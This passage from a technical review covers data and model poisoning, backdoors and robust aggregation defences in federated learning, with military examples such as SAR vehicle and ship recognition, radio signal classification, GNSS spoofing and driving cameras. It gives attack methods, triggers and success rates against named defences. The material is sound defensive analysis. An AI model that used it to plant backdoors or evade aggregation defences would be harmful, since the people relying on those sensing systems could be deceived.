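Liu and Papadimitratos turned disagreement between sensors into training labels. Their system estimates a phone's position from mobile and Wi-Fi networks, motion sensors and satellite navigation, and measures how far the satellite-derived position is from this combined estimate. It limits extreme distances, rescales them all to between 0 and 1, and uses the results as labels for how likely spoofing is, so no one has to label the data by hand. Each phone trains a neural network to predict the label from its position data and from properties of the satellite signals, such as their strength. A server then combines the networks by federated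 averaging.

The data came from six phones on 85 drives at Jammertest 2024, a Norwegian event where participants test equipment against real jamming and spoofing. Liu and Papadimitratos measured performance by the probability that the detector ranks a spoofed moment above a genuine one. On drives not used in training, the federated model scored 86.7%, the centrally trained model 86.5%, and the position comparison that produced the labels 83.4%. The federated model did better than the position comparison probably because it could also use the signal properties. A detector trained on one phone model did badly on others, which suggests that a navy with several types of receiver would need training data from all of them.

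The labels are only as accurate as the reference. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker leaves the mobile and Wi-Fi networks alone. If an attacker spoofed those too, the positions could agree, and the phone would label spoofed signals as normal. A ship at sea may have no such networks to compare with, so it would have to rely on radar, charts or its motion sensors. Also, if each phone rescales only its own data, as the description suggests, a phone that has never been spoofed will still give its largest ordinary errors a label of 1.

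Of the experiments with spoofed signals described here, this one is the closest to federated training on a battlefield. But every node was honest, and the spoofed signals were included deliberately to train the model. Phones test each other's updates before the server accepts them, which Liu and Papadimitratos intended as a way to filter out poor data. They leave defences against malicious nodes to future work.

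### Keeping a record of where labels came from

Some deceptions are discovered only later, as happened when the BBC identified the Boykiy. A node can then correct its training set if it has kept a record of each label's origin. For a label copied from AIS, the record would include the message, the time, the receiver and the identification code. The server can't search the images, but it can send all nodes a notice that a certain code was false between certain dates. Each node then relabels or deletes the affected images.

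Simple checks can stop some false labels before training. A search of the ship register would have flagged the Khat Shekan. The tracks off the Emirates didn't match the ships' reported headings, and the analytics company Kpler began filtering out such false transits, according to Schuler. The Boykiy might have passed both checks, since its code had belonged to another vessel and its position was genuine.

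A model that has learned from false labels retains their effects even after the data is corrected. To remove them, the server has to return to a version of the model from before the deception and repeat the later training rounds. This is possible only if the server has kept old versions and the nodes have kept their recordings. A drone can't take part in the repeated rounds if it has been shot down or its recordings have been overwritten.

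## From 2022: The dispute over how large the threat is

Many of the attacks in the literature require the attacker to control a large share of the nodes. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that attackers will almost never control that large a share of a large civilian federation, and that simple defences are enough against the smaller shares they will control. Two of the four authors had built the Min-Max attack, and the other two worked at Google. The paper appeared at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded it.

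### The price of a quarter of a billion phones

Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the nodes. Buying them would cost more than $6 billion at the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker could instead hide malicious code in a popular app, but would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of the nodes, but could probably take over the server as well.

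Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of untargeted attack realistic. In one, the attacker can't see the model and corrupts the data on at most 0.1% of the nodes, once, before training begins. In the other, the attacker breaks into at most 0.01% of the nodes, sees the model whenever the server selects one of those nodes, and sends a new false update each time. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed that 20% to 50% of nodes were compromised. Both of the lower limits are estimates from surveys and discussions among specialists, because nobody has counted how many phones are compromised in practice.

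With plain averaging, a model trained across 34,000 simulated nodes read handwriting with 83.4% accuracy. Poisoned data on 0.1% of the nodes lowered accuracy to 81.4%, and false updates from 0.01% of them lowered it to 73.4%. A later passage in the paper gives different drops in accuracy, about 5 percentage points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates, so the individual figures are uncertain.

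The losses are small because the server picks at most 50 nodes per round. If 0.01% of the nodes are malicious, one of them takes part about once in 200 rounds. But if the server simply averages the updates, a single huge one can stop the model from learning anything more, as Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge. They reported the best accuracy that the model reached in any round, which may have come before the first attack. An operator would get that accuracy only by testing each version of the model and keeping the best.

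The results for simple defences are more convincing. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point at the realistic shares of compromised nodes. Clipping takes hardly more computation than averaging. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than 5 points even when 0.1% of the nodes sent false updates for 5,000 rounds. A limit on how many examples each node may contribute also stopped most of the damage from poisoned data.

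All these tests measured overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, so their reassuring findings don't cover an attack that makes a model classify one type of missile boat as a ferry.

### One captured ship in ten

In a federation of ten ships, the smallest share an attacker can capture is one ship, or 10% of the nodes. That is 1,000 times the 0.01% ceiling for false updates. The federation would need 10,000 nodes for one captured node to make up 0.01%. Counting each ship's radar, camera and drone as separate nodes wouldn't lower the captured share. Ships also lack the protection that phones get from being rarely selected for training.

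In the critique's own experiments, attackers who held 10% of the nodes and had large amounts of poisoned data did serious damage despite clipping. In the earlier digit test by Yin and colleagues, reversing the labels on one machine in ten lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 17 percentage points.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of 2 to 100 organisations separately and consider false updates impractical there. Their examples are banks and hospitals, which are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to stay inside such an organisation's systems for many rounds and risk prosecution. The researchers therefore tested only poisoned data, in a simulation where each organisation collected records from many people. The poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging, because honest contributors greatly outnumbered those supplying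 poisoned data.

Some of this reasoning doesn't apply to warships. Contracts don't bind an enemy state, and an enemy state's intelligence service has little to fear from foreign courts. A ship's radar data also doesn't come from hundreds of independent people whose honest records would dilute a false one. Allies maintain their software to different standards, too. If three of the ten ships belong to a partner that is slow to install security updates, the enemy could use one flaw to compromise all three, which is the most that Krum can tolerate.

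Other parts of the argument still hold. A navy usually notices when it loses a patrol boat, and can revoke the boat's cryptographic keys before the next training round. To poison the model for long, an enemy would have to compromise a ship undetected, through its software, a supplier or a crew member. An enemy with that access might prefer to read the ship's orders or switch off its radar at a critical moment.

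The 10% figure also doesn't measure how likely a capture is. If each of the ten ships independently has a 2% chance of being compromised during a year, there is an 82% chance that none is compromised and a 1.6% chance that two or more are. In a federation of a million phones with the same risk, the compromised share would always be close to 2%. A navy would usually face no false updates and occasionally face a great many, so an average share is a poor guide to what it needs. Flaws shared between ships make multiple compromises more likely than the 1.6% calculated here.

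Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, prefer to design for an attacker with almost complete knowledge, as cryptographers do, rather than rely on estimates of the likely attacker. A system that withstands such an opponent also withstands weaker ones. This approach suits a navy that can't estimate its enemy's access, but it can mean accepting the drawbacks of protection in every round, including the many without an attack.

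### Three sensors in Arctic waters

Even if few nodes were captured, the size of the threat would remain in dispute, because honest nodes can look like captured ones. Suppose seven of ten sensors watch temperate waters and three watch the Arctic, where drifting ice fills the radar picture with echoes. For one parameter, the temperate sensors report a change of 0 and the Arctic sensors report 1. If all ten are honest, the correct result is 0.3. If the enemy has captured the three Arctic sensors and made up their values, the correct result is 0, the average of the seven honest ones.

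The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them. More rounds of training don't help if the numbers keep coming in the same pattern.

The same reasoning works for any share $\alpha$ of unusual nodes at a distance $D$ from the others. The two correct answers are $\alpha D$ apart, so the squared error is at least $\alpha^2D^2/4$ in one of the cases. If all the nodes are honest, the variance of their updates is $\zeta^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)D^2$. Substituting this gives

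$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{4(1-\alpha)}\,\zeta^2.$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a corresponding limit for complete training runs. In the worst case, no algorithm can reduce the squared gradient of the honest nodes' loss below a constant times $\alpha\zeta^2$, however long it trains. This limit is zero only if there are no liars ($\alpha = 0$) or all honest nodes agree ($\zeta = 0$). Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe a method that reaches the limit to within a constant factor, so no other method can improve on its worst case by more than that factor.

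The older rules do much worse than the limit requires, and can fail even when every node is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest nodes that held different mixes of digits, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. A ship classifier that failed this way would recognise common vessels such as fishing boats and ferries, but not rarer ones such as missile boats.

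Attackers can exploit this weakness through what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, in which every captured node copies the update of the same honest node. Each copy is a genuine update, so no filter can detect it as false, but together the copies give too much weight to that node's surroundings. When 5 of 25 nodes did this, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum.

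### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, first averages the updates in small groups, as Chen, Su and Xu had done. It forms the groups at random in each round and can pass the averages to any robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance, so an unusual honest node stands out less, but they can also double the share of false values.

Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. If the server expects $f$ liars among $n$ nodes, it replaces each update $x_i$ by the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including $x_i$ itself:

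$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. It then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. The table shows the results for the ten sensors when the final rule is the median. In the second column, the three Arctic sensors are captured and send 100 instead of 1.

| Method | Honest Arctic sensors send 1 (correct result: 0.3) | Captured Arctic sensors send 100 (correct result: 0) |
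|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3 | 30 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Bucketing in pairs, then median | 0.5 in two-thirds of rounds, otherwise 0 | 50 in two-thirds of rounds, otherwise 0 |
| Neighbour mixing for one expected liar, then median | 0.22 | 22 |
| Neighbour mixing for three expected liars, then median | 0 | 0 |

The median alone excludes the Arctic sensors in every round. Bucketing gives them the right influence over many rounds, 0.33 on average, but lets three captured sensors ruin most rounds. Neighbour mixing includes the Arctic sensors when the server is configured for one captured sensor and excludes them when it is configured for three. In this example, each method that lets the Arctic sensors contribute also lets in the attack, as expected from the lower bound.

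Real updates don't fall into two such neat groups, and mixing does better in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on very uneven data across 17 nodes, four of which were malicious. They ran five attacks against each defence and recorded its lowest accuracy. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Final rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
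| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Neighbour mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy with every aggregation rule, while bucketing made the geometric median perform worse. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to bucketing's random grouping, which sometimes places malicious clients where they do the most harm. The best combination was still 19 percentage points less accurate than training without an attack.

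The theory is less encouraging for small federations. Let $\kappa$ be a rule's worst-case ratio, the measure used earlier to compare Krum with Multi-Krum. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing gives a ratio of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

With one compromised node in a hundred, this reduces a ratio of 5 to less than 0.5. With three compromised nodes in ten, the limit is $3.4\,(\kappa+1)$, which is always higher than the original $\kappa$. The proof therefore does not guarantee any improvement for ten ships, although the experiment with 17 nodes suggests that they might get one.

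Momentum deals with a different source of variation. Each node sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g,$$

and with $\beta = 0.9$ this covers roughly the last ten. Random differences between batches of images largely cancel out, which leaves less room for attacks that hide in them. An Arctic sensor differs from the others for a lasting reason, so its running average stays unusual. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues against two attacks of this kind, momentum was not enough without bucketing.

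They also identified an exception to the lower bound. If one model can fit every honest node's data, the nodes' updates increasingly agree as training proceeds, and an update that still pushes the model in a different direction stands out. Large neural networks often come close to fitting all the data. A sufficiently large ship classifier might learn both ice and open water, in which case the Arctic sensors would stop looking like outliers. But no model can fit the data of two allies who label the same coastguard cutter differently. Agreeing on a list of ship classes could therefore make an attack easier to detect.

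### Attacks and defences under equal conditions

*SoK* avoids the differences in test conditions that Raj and colleagues complain of. It compared 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations, using datasets of digits and photographs, evenly and unevenly distributed data, and two ways of training. All nodes took part in every round, as ships probably would. The table gives averages over the attacks and settings for some of the defences.

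| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning: digits | Accuracy under model poisoning: photographs | Success of targeted attacks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73% | 69% | 42% |
| Clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 39% | 41% | 81% |

Clipping preserved overall accuracy better than Krum did, as one would expect from the 2022 critique. Against targeted attacks, which the critique did not cover, clipping was hardly better than plain averaging. Bucketing followed by Krum came last in all three columns, probably because malicious clients corrupted too many groups. The benchmark did not include neighbour mixing.

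FLTrust had the best averages, but its server held clean examples from the same distribution as the nodes' data. With uneven data, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% under model poisoning, compared with about 66% for the next best defences. *SoK* concludes that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

Crude attacks were surprisingly effective. On photographs, random noise lowered the average accuracy across all defences from 71% to 50%, about as much as the tailored attack by Fang and colleagues and far more than Min-Max. Rules such as the median handle noise well, but several newer defences are designed to detect particular patterns and miss random noise. A navy that chose its defence only for subtle attacks could therefore remain vulnerable to simple ones.

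In *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues simulated up to 5,000 phones, sensors and gateways, well beyond the usual number of nodes, with 10% to 30% of them malicious. They report that attacks succeeded 78% of the time on average and that no defence detected more than 31% of the false updates. They also warn that robust rules may discard honest updates from unreliable sensors.

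These figures deserve little weight. For each robust rule, the paper gives exactly the same success rate against all four types of attack, for instance 76.0% with Krum, which is implausible for attacks as different as random updates and backdoors. For plain averaging, the success rate is 87.9% in one table, but the four rates in another average 78%. Atmoko and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls twice as fast beyond 2,000 devices, but in their results the decline is nearly constant, at about 0.3 percentage points per 100 devices. The assumed shares of malicious devices would mean up to 1,500 captured devices, the kind of assumption Shejwalkar and colleagues had criticised.

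### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues attribute the repeated failure of backdoor defences to how far false updates deviate from honest ones. Outlier filters and size limits, which they call the anvil, work against large deviations. Further training of the shared model on clean data, which they call the hammer, can erase a weakly planted backdoor but not a strongly planted one. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose a deviation that the defence handles badly. If the server uses both, an update that deviates little enough to pass the filter may plant a backdoor weak enough for the further training to erase.

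Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 nodes. Their attacker knew the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. Against Krum, for example, it searched the line between the honest average and its own backdoored update for the most harmful point that Krum would still select. They counted a defence as broken when the attack success rate reached 50%. Multi-Metrics, one of the filters in the table, compares updates by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% with the best scores.

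| First defence | Captured nodes needed to break it alone | Needed with further training on clean data | Attack success rate with both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |

The clean training also failed against a single captured node when the server used no other defence. Three of the combinations withstood eight captured nodes out of 20, the largest number tested. They did much better than any single defence, including when the nodes had uneven data. But an attack success rate of 36% means that the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the images with the trigger. The three combinations also lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from the 85% that an undefended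 model reached.

Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that some combination can stop every backdoor. In their tests, they assume that the best attack on the filter alone is also the best attack on the filter and clean training together, so an attack designed for both might do better. The server also needs clean images. The main test used 2,000, slightly fewer than the average node held. They did not test backdoors tied to rare inputs. If the clean images include no missile boats, further training may not remove a false rule about them.

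## From 2022: Tests on radar images, radio signals and camera data

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on images of handwritten digits or clothing, or on small colour photographs. From 2022, a few groups still simulated the networks but used data closer to what a defence network records: radar images of tanks and ships, radio signals, and footage from car and surveillance cameras.

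### Why speckle helps an attacker

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, such as stones or ripples. These echoes strengthen or cancel each other depending on each surface's exact distance from the radar, so even a flat field looks grainy, an effect called speckle.

Speckle multiplies the brightness of a pixel, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, describe it with a Gamma distribution. If a pixel has an average brightness of $\mu$, its standard deviation is

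$$\sigma = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{L}},$$

where $L$ is roughly the number of independent views that the radar averages. They set $L$ to 3 when they generate artificial speckle. A pixel with an average brightness of 100 then typically varies by about 58 in either direction.

A faint trigger is hard to find among such variations. Most of a SAR image's energy also lies in its low frequencies, the broad patterns that change slowly across the picture, and an attacker can hide a trigger there without visibly distorting the image. Hou and colleagues add that speckle makes honest updates vary more, so a server that rejects unusual updates may reject honest ones. They didn't test this separately, for instance by measuring the attack success rate at different levels of speckle.

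### Backdoors in a vehicle classifier

Hou and colleagues used two public datasets. MSTAR contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. OpenSARShip, the dataset that pairs ship images with AIS messages, supplied six classes of civilian ship. Ten nodes held uneven mixes of the classes, and the server selected five nodes in each of 200 rounds. The captured nodes blended a bright three-by-three-pixel pattern into the low frequencies of some of their images and gave those images a false label.

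The table shows the results for the vehicles. NADAFD is the defence Hou and colleagues propose, and Lockdown is a 2023 defence designed for ordinary photographs.

| Defence | Attack success rate with 1, 2 and 3 captured nodes | Overall accuracy with 1, 2 and 3 captured nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85%, 96%, 99% | 92.8%, 88.6%, 83.5% |
| Krum | 41%, 52%, 69% | 91.5%, 87.3%, 83.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 35%, 47%, 66% | 91.9%, 88.1%, 84.5% |
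| Lockdown | 9%, 16%, 25% | 92.1%, 89.2%, 85.9% |
| NADAFD | 3%, 6%, 10% | 93.4%, 93.5%, 88.4% |

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of the backdoor. With one captured node and plain averaging, the model misclassified 85% of the marked images, but its accuracy was only about two percentage points below the 95.0% reached in a test without an attack. With three captured nodes, the drop was large enough for an operator to notice, but accuracy was still little help in telling which defence was working. Plain averaging, Krum and the median were within about one point of each other in accuracy, while their attack success rates ranged from 66% to 99%.

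The older rules performed poorly partly because only five of the ten nodes were selected in each round. Krum, which applies the update closest to its neighbours, can tolerate one malicious update out of five, and the median can tolerate two. If three of the ten nodes are captured, at least two of them are among the selected five in half of all rounds, and all three are in about one round in 12. Ten ships that all took part in every round would avoid these unlucky draws. However, a single captured node never exceeds Krum's limit, and its backdoor still worked on 41% of the marked images.

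The ship images gave similar results. When the captured nodes attacked in every round, the success rate was 99% with plain averaging, 74% with Krum, 68% with the median and 11% with NADAFD. Poisoning the data in only one round still gave a 96% success rate with plain averaging. This is surprising, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that data poisoning in a single round achieved almost nothing. Their attacker had only one of the ten nodes in that round, so a larger share of captured nodes in the ship test may explain some of the difference. The timing matters too, since a backdoor planted near the end of training has little time to fade.

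### How NADAFD works

NADAFD has three components. The server begins by comparing the updates at several levels of detail, using a wavelet transform. The simplest version, which Hou and colleagues chose, replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers by their average and their difference, and then does the same to the averages. After three such steps, the server squares the results to get an energy $E_i$ for node $i$ at every position. It marks the positions where

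$$\max_i E_i - \min_i E_i > \zeta\,\bar{D},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average of this difference over all positions and $\zeta$ sets the sensitivity. A mark means that the nodes disagree unusually strongly there, which may be the effect of a backdoor.

The server then makes special training images from a small public or synthetic set:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\,(1 + N) + \xi\,T\,M.$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $N$ is artificial speckle, $T$ is the trigger pattern, $\xi$ is its strength, and $M$ restricts the trigger to the marked regions. The nodes train on both their own images and these correctly labeled ones, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger.

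The last component gives each node a score for how much its behaviour changed since the previous round:

$$H_i = \gamma\,\lVert \Delta_i^{r} - \Delta_i^{r-1} \rVert + \delta\,D_{\text{KL}}(f_i^{r}, f_i^{r-1}).$$

The first term compares the node's updates $\Delta_i$ in rounds $r$ and $r-1$, and the second compares the outputs $f_i$ of its model. A node with a higher score has less weight in the average, and a node whose score is above a threshold has no weight.

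Each component of the system reduced the attack's success rate. On the vehicle images, with uneven data and an attack in every round, the rate was 9% with the full system, 25% without the wavelet comparison, 16% without the special training images and 15% without the scores.

### What the radar results leave open

The formula for the training images contains $T$, the symbol Hou and colleagues also use for the attacker's trigger, but they don't explain how a server would learn the trigger. The marked regions would not reveal it, because Hou and colleagues concede that these regions don't show exactly where the trigger is in an image. If their server used the real trigger, the results show how well nodes can unlearn a known pattern, which is much easier than defending against an unknown one.

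Another weakness is that the scores measure change from one round to the next, so they could make an attacker who poisons steadily look reliable and an honest radar that runs into drifting ice look suspicious. In the one run that Hou and colleagues plot, captured nodes scored clearly worse than honest ones throughout. But no attacker in these tests tried to look reliable by keeping its score low. Although Hou and colleagues describe attackers who change their trigger from round to round, they used a fixed trigger and did not adapt the attack to the defence.

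The datasets are small. The nodes divided 2,814 vehicle images or 1,200 ship images among themselves for training, an average of about 280 vehicle images or 120 ship images per node. A captured node that poisoned 30% of its ship images would have changed only about 36, but that is 3% of all the ship images used for training. None of the ship classes are warships.

The trigger existed only in image files. Hou and colleagues mention sensor spoofing as a possible way to insert a trigger, and they adapted their pattern from research on triggers that someone could physically build. A real reflector would look different from every angle, and the radar would process its echo before it became part of an image. The results therefore apply to an adversary who controls a node's stored data, but provide little evidence about one who can only put an object in front of the radar.

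### Monitoring the sensor instead of the signal

Radio sensing is the other area where researchers have worked with data of military interest. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues studied spectrum falsification with partial funding from Switzerland's defence procurement office. They collected data from four real sensors in Zurich and Zug, each a Raspberry Pi with a radio receiver. Their shared model learns how a healthy sensor uses its processor, memory and files, so that it can flag a sensor on which malicious software is falsifying the readings. It doesn't examine the radio signals themselves.

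They ran eight kinds of this software and recorded 75 measurements of each device's activity every 50 seconds. They created 12 nodes from three sensors' data. With honest nodes, the model recognised six of the eight kinds every time. The other two repeated old readings or copied the same reading across several frequencies. The model missed nearly all cases of these two because they hardly changed how the computer behaved.

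Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues then had some nodes sabotage the training. When the nodes learned only what normal activity looks like, one such node among 12 could present malicious activity as normal. With plain averaging, this pushed the model's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, below 70%. The coordinate-wise median gave the best protection. But when the nodes learned from labelled examples of normal and malicious activity, the median performed poorly, especially on the older type of Raspberry Pi. Only a third of the nodes had that type, and the median probably discarded their legitimate updates, the same problem as with the desert camera among harbour cameras.

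### Poisoned examples for a signal classifier

A receiver can also try to identify the kind of signal it has picked up, for example by its modulation, the way in which the transmitter encodes information on a radio wave. Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, divided a standard dataset with ten types of modulation among ten nodes. From round 25, three of the nodes altered every training signal by

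$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert},$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the direction in which a change to the signal $x$ raises the model's loss fastest, and $P$ is the power of the change. Attackers normally use this formula for evasion. Here the nodes trained on the altered signals with the correct labels. Wang and colleagues call this model poisoning, but the nodes otherwise trained normally and sent in the result unchanged, so by the definitions used here it is data poisoning.

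The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by under plain averaging. The random noise had the same power as the calculated changes.

| Attack by three of ten nodes | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | About 5 | About 4 |
| Random noise | About 14 | About 13 |
| Calculated changes | 31 | 17 |

Wang and colleagues' figures put the change at 8.1 decibels above the background noise and the signal at 10 decibels above it. The change therefore had about 65% of the signal's power, although the paper describes the changes as imperceptible. It might pass for heavy noise on a chart, but a receiver that measured its noise level should detect it. A weaker version, with about 47% of the signal's power, still caused a 23-point drop on even data.

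Uneven data weakened this attack, whereas the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that uneven data make poisoning easier. In the uneven test, each node had only three types of signal, so a captured node could corrupt only those. The network also had no defence, and uneven data help an attacker mainly by making defences unreliable. A follow-up study measured this effect.

### Honest radios that defences reject

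In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023), which the US Office of Naval Research partly funded, the server keeps 500 clean signals covering eight of the ten types. It tests every node's model on them and excludes any node whose accuracy is below

$$\Xi = \xi - \gamma.$$

Here $\xi$ is the accuracy of the current shared model, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance of 30 to 40 percentage points that grows as the nodes' outputs differ more from each other. The tolerance allows for honest nodes with poor receivers or unusual signals.

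The defence, called USD-FL, worked well against a stronger, step-by-step version of the calculated changes. With three of ten nodes captured, accuracy on even data stayed within one point of its level without an attack, and accuracy on uneven data stayed within four points. Wang and colleagues found that the median treated honest nodes as attackers about 34% of the time and the trimmed mean about 38%, compared with at most 0.3% for USD-FL. When the attack was weak and the data uneven, the two older rules did slightly worse than no defence, probably because they discarded useful updates to stop an attack that did little damage.

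The method is cruder than its description suggests, because the server nearly always subtracts either 30 or 40 points from the shared model's accuracy to set the cutoff. With the published settings, the tolerance rises from its minimum to its maximum when the average difference between nodes grows by less than 5%. When the shared model is 75% accurate, a node passes if its model reaches 45%. That is enough to catch attackers who wreck their models, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact would pass easily.

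Wang and colleagues also simulated networks in which new nodes replaced up to 30% of the existing ones every ten rounds. A version with a lower threshold for newcomers gained at least three points on uneven data. Ships that come and go would need this lower threshold, but an attacker could abuse it by leaving and rejoining the network.

### Vaccines against false spectrum reports

In federated spectrum sensing, radios train a shared model to recognise which channels are free. Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*, simulated 100 radios, with the server selecting ten per round. When 30 radios reversed their labels, they were sometimes a majority of the selected ten, which should happen in about 4% of rounds. Accuracy under median and trimmed-mean aggregation fell sharply when they were. FLTrust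 did better, but still gave some weight to false updates.

Their defence, SSVax, has the server simulate an attack by training the model on a small trusted dataset with deliberately reversed labels. The resulting update, which Pham and colleagues call a vaccine, shows what a false update would look like in that round. The server then sorts the updates it receives into two groups. The first has the vaccine as its fixed centre, while the centre of the second moves to the average of its members. The server uses only the updates in the second group.

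Suppose the vaccine for one parameter is −1 and five radios send 0.9, 1.1, −0.8, −0.9 and −1.2. The server groups the last three with the vaccine and averages the other two to get 1.0. The median of all five would have been −0.8. Pham and colleagues report that SSVax withstood both targeted and untargeted data poisoning, even with a large share of malicious radios. But the vaccine has to resemble the real attack, and an enemy's method is harder to guess than a reversed label. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that protection may vary if the attackers target a different channel from the one the server expected.

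Pham and colleagues also dealt with the shortage of labelled data. The shared model labels each radio's recordings, and the radio then corrects the least plausible labels by signal energy. It changes the weakest recordings labelled "in use" to "free" and the strongest ones labelled "free" to "in use". Accuracy came close to that of training on fully labelled data, although the server had only a small labelled set. An outsider who transmits on an empty channel would exploit this correction, since an honest radio would measure high energy and label the channel "in use", but the study considered only attacks from captured or fake radios. Its real signals came from a single receiver, so the simulated radios lacked the differences in antenna and location that make honest updates differ.

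*Protection Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-Based Spectrum Sensing* (2025) presents a method that continuously monitors the sensors' models and excludes any it classifies as attacked. The method does not need to know in advance which sensors are genuine. In simulations of the most severe targeted attacks, it cut the probability of false alarms by 89% and raised the probability of detection by 16%.

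### Cameras on cars

The most detailed camera test concerns driving. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) simulated 40 cars that learn to predict their path from a camera image. They used about 80,000 images recorded in 14 European countries. Each car received 60 new images per round, because real cars may lack the storage to keep old ones. The correct paths came from satellite navigation and motion sensors, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Spoofed navigation signals could corrupt these labels, as false AIS messages can corrupt ship labels, but Garg and colleagues did not test this.

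Four of the cars were malicious, and the server selected ten of the 40 in each of 30 rounds. In an attack called FLStealth, a malicious car trains an honest model $\theta_H$ and then a false one $\theta_B$ that minimises

$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B).$$

The first term rewards a large prediction error, and the second keeps the false model's parameters close to those of the honest model. The table shows the shared model's average error, where lower is better. Loss Defence tests each car's model on the server's own images and excludes the four worst.

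| Defence | No attack | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.1 | 340 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.2 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.0 | 484 |
| Krum | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Loss Defence | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The huge values probably come from a few disastrous rounds. The trimmed mean removed only two values at each end, so an extreme malicious value could remain when the server selected three or more of the malicious cars, which happened in about 4% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 rounds is 72%. Garg and colleagues averaged the error over ten runs, so one very bad run could dominate the result.

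They also planted a backdoor that makes the car turn right when a red square appears in the image. The malicious cars added the square to 30% of their images and changed the last five of the 17 points on the correct path. Garg and colleagues call Loss Defence effective against the backdoor in one passage but write in another that the attack evaded every defence. This contradiction arises partly because their measure averages the error over all 17 points, so a false turn at the far end has little effect on it. Multi-Krum had the best score, but the model trained with it still predicted the turn.

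To test a physical trigger, Garg and colleagues photographed a person beside a road in Singapore holding up a computer screen with the pattern, and the poisoned model predicted a turn to the right. It predicted a reasonable path for the same photograph with the person edited out. The edit removed the person as well as the pattern, so a fairer comparison would have shown the person with a blank screen.

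### Surveillance video and darkness as a trigger

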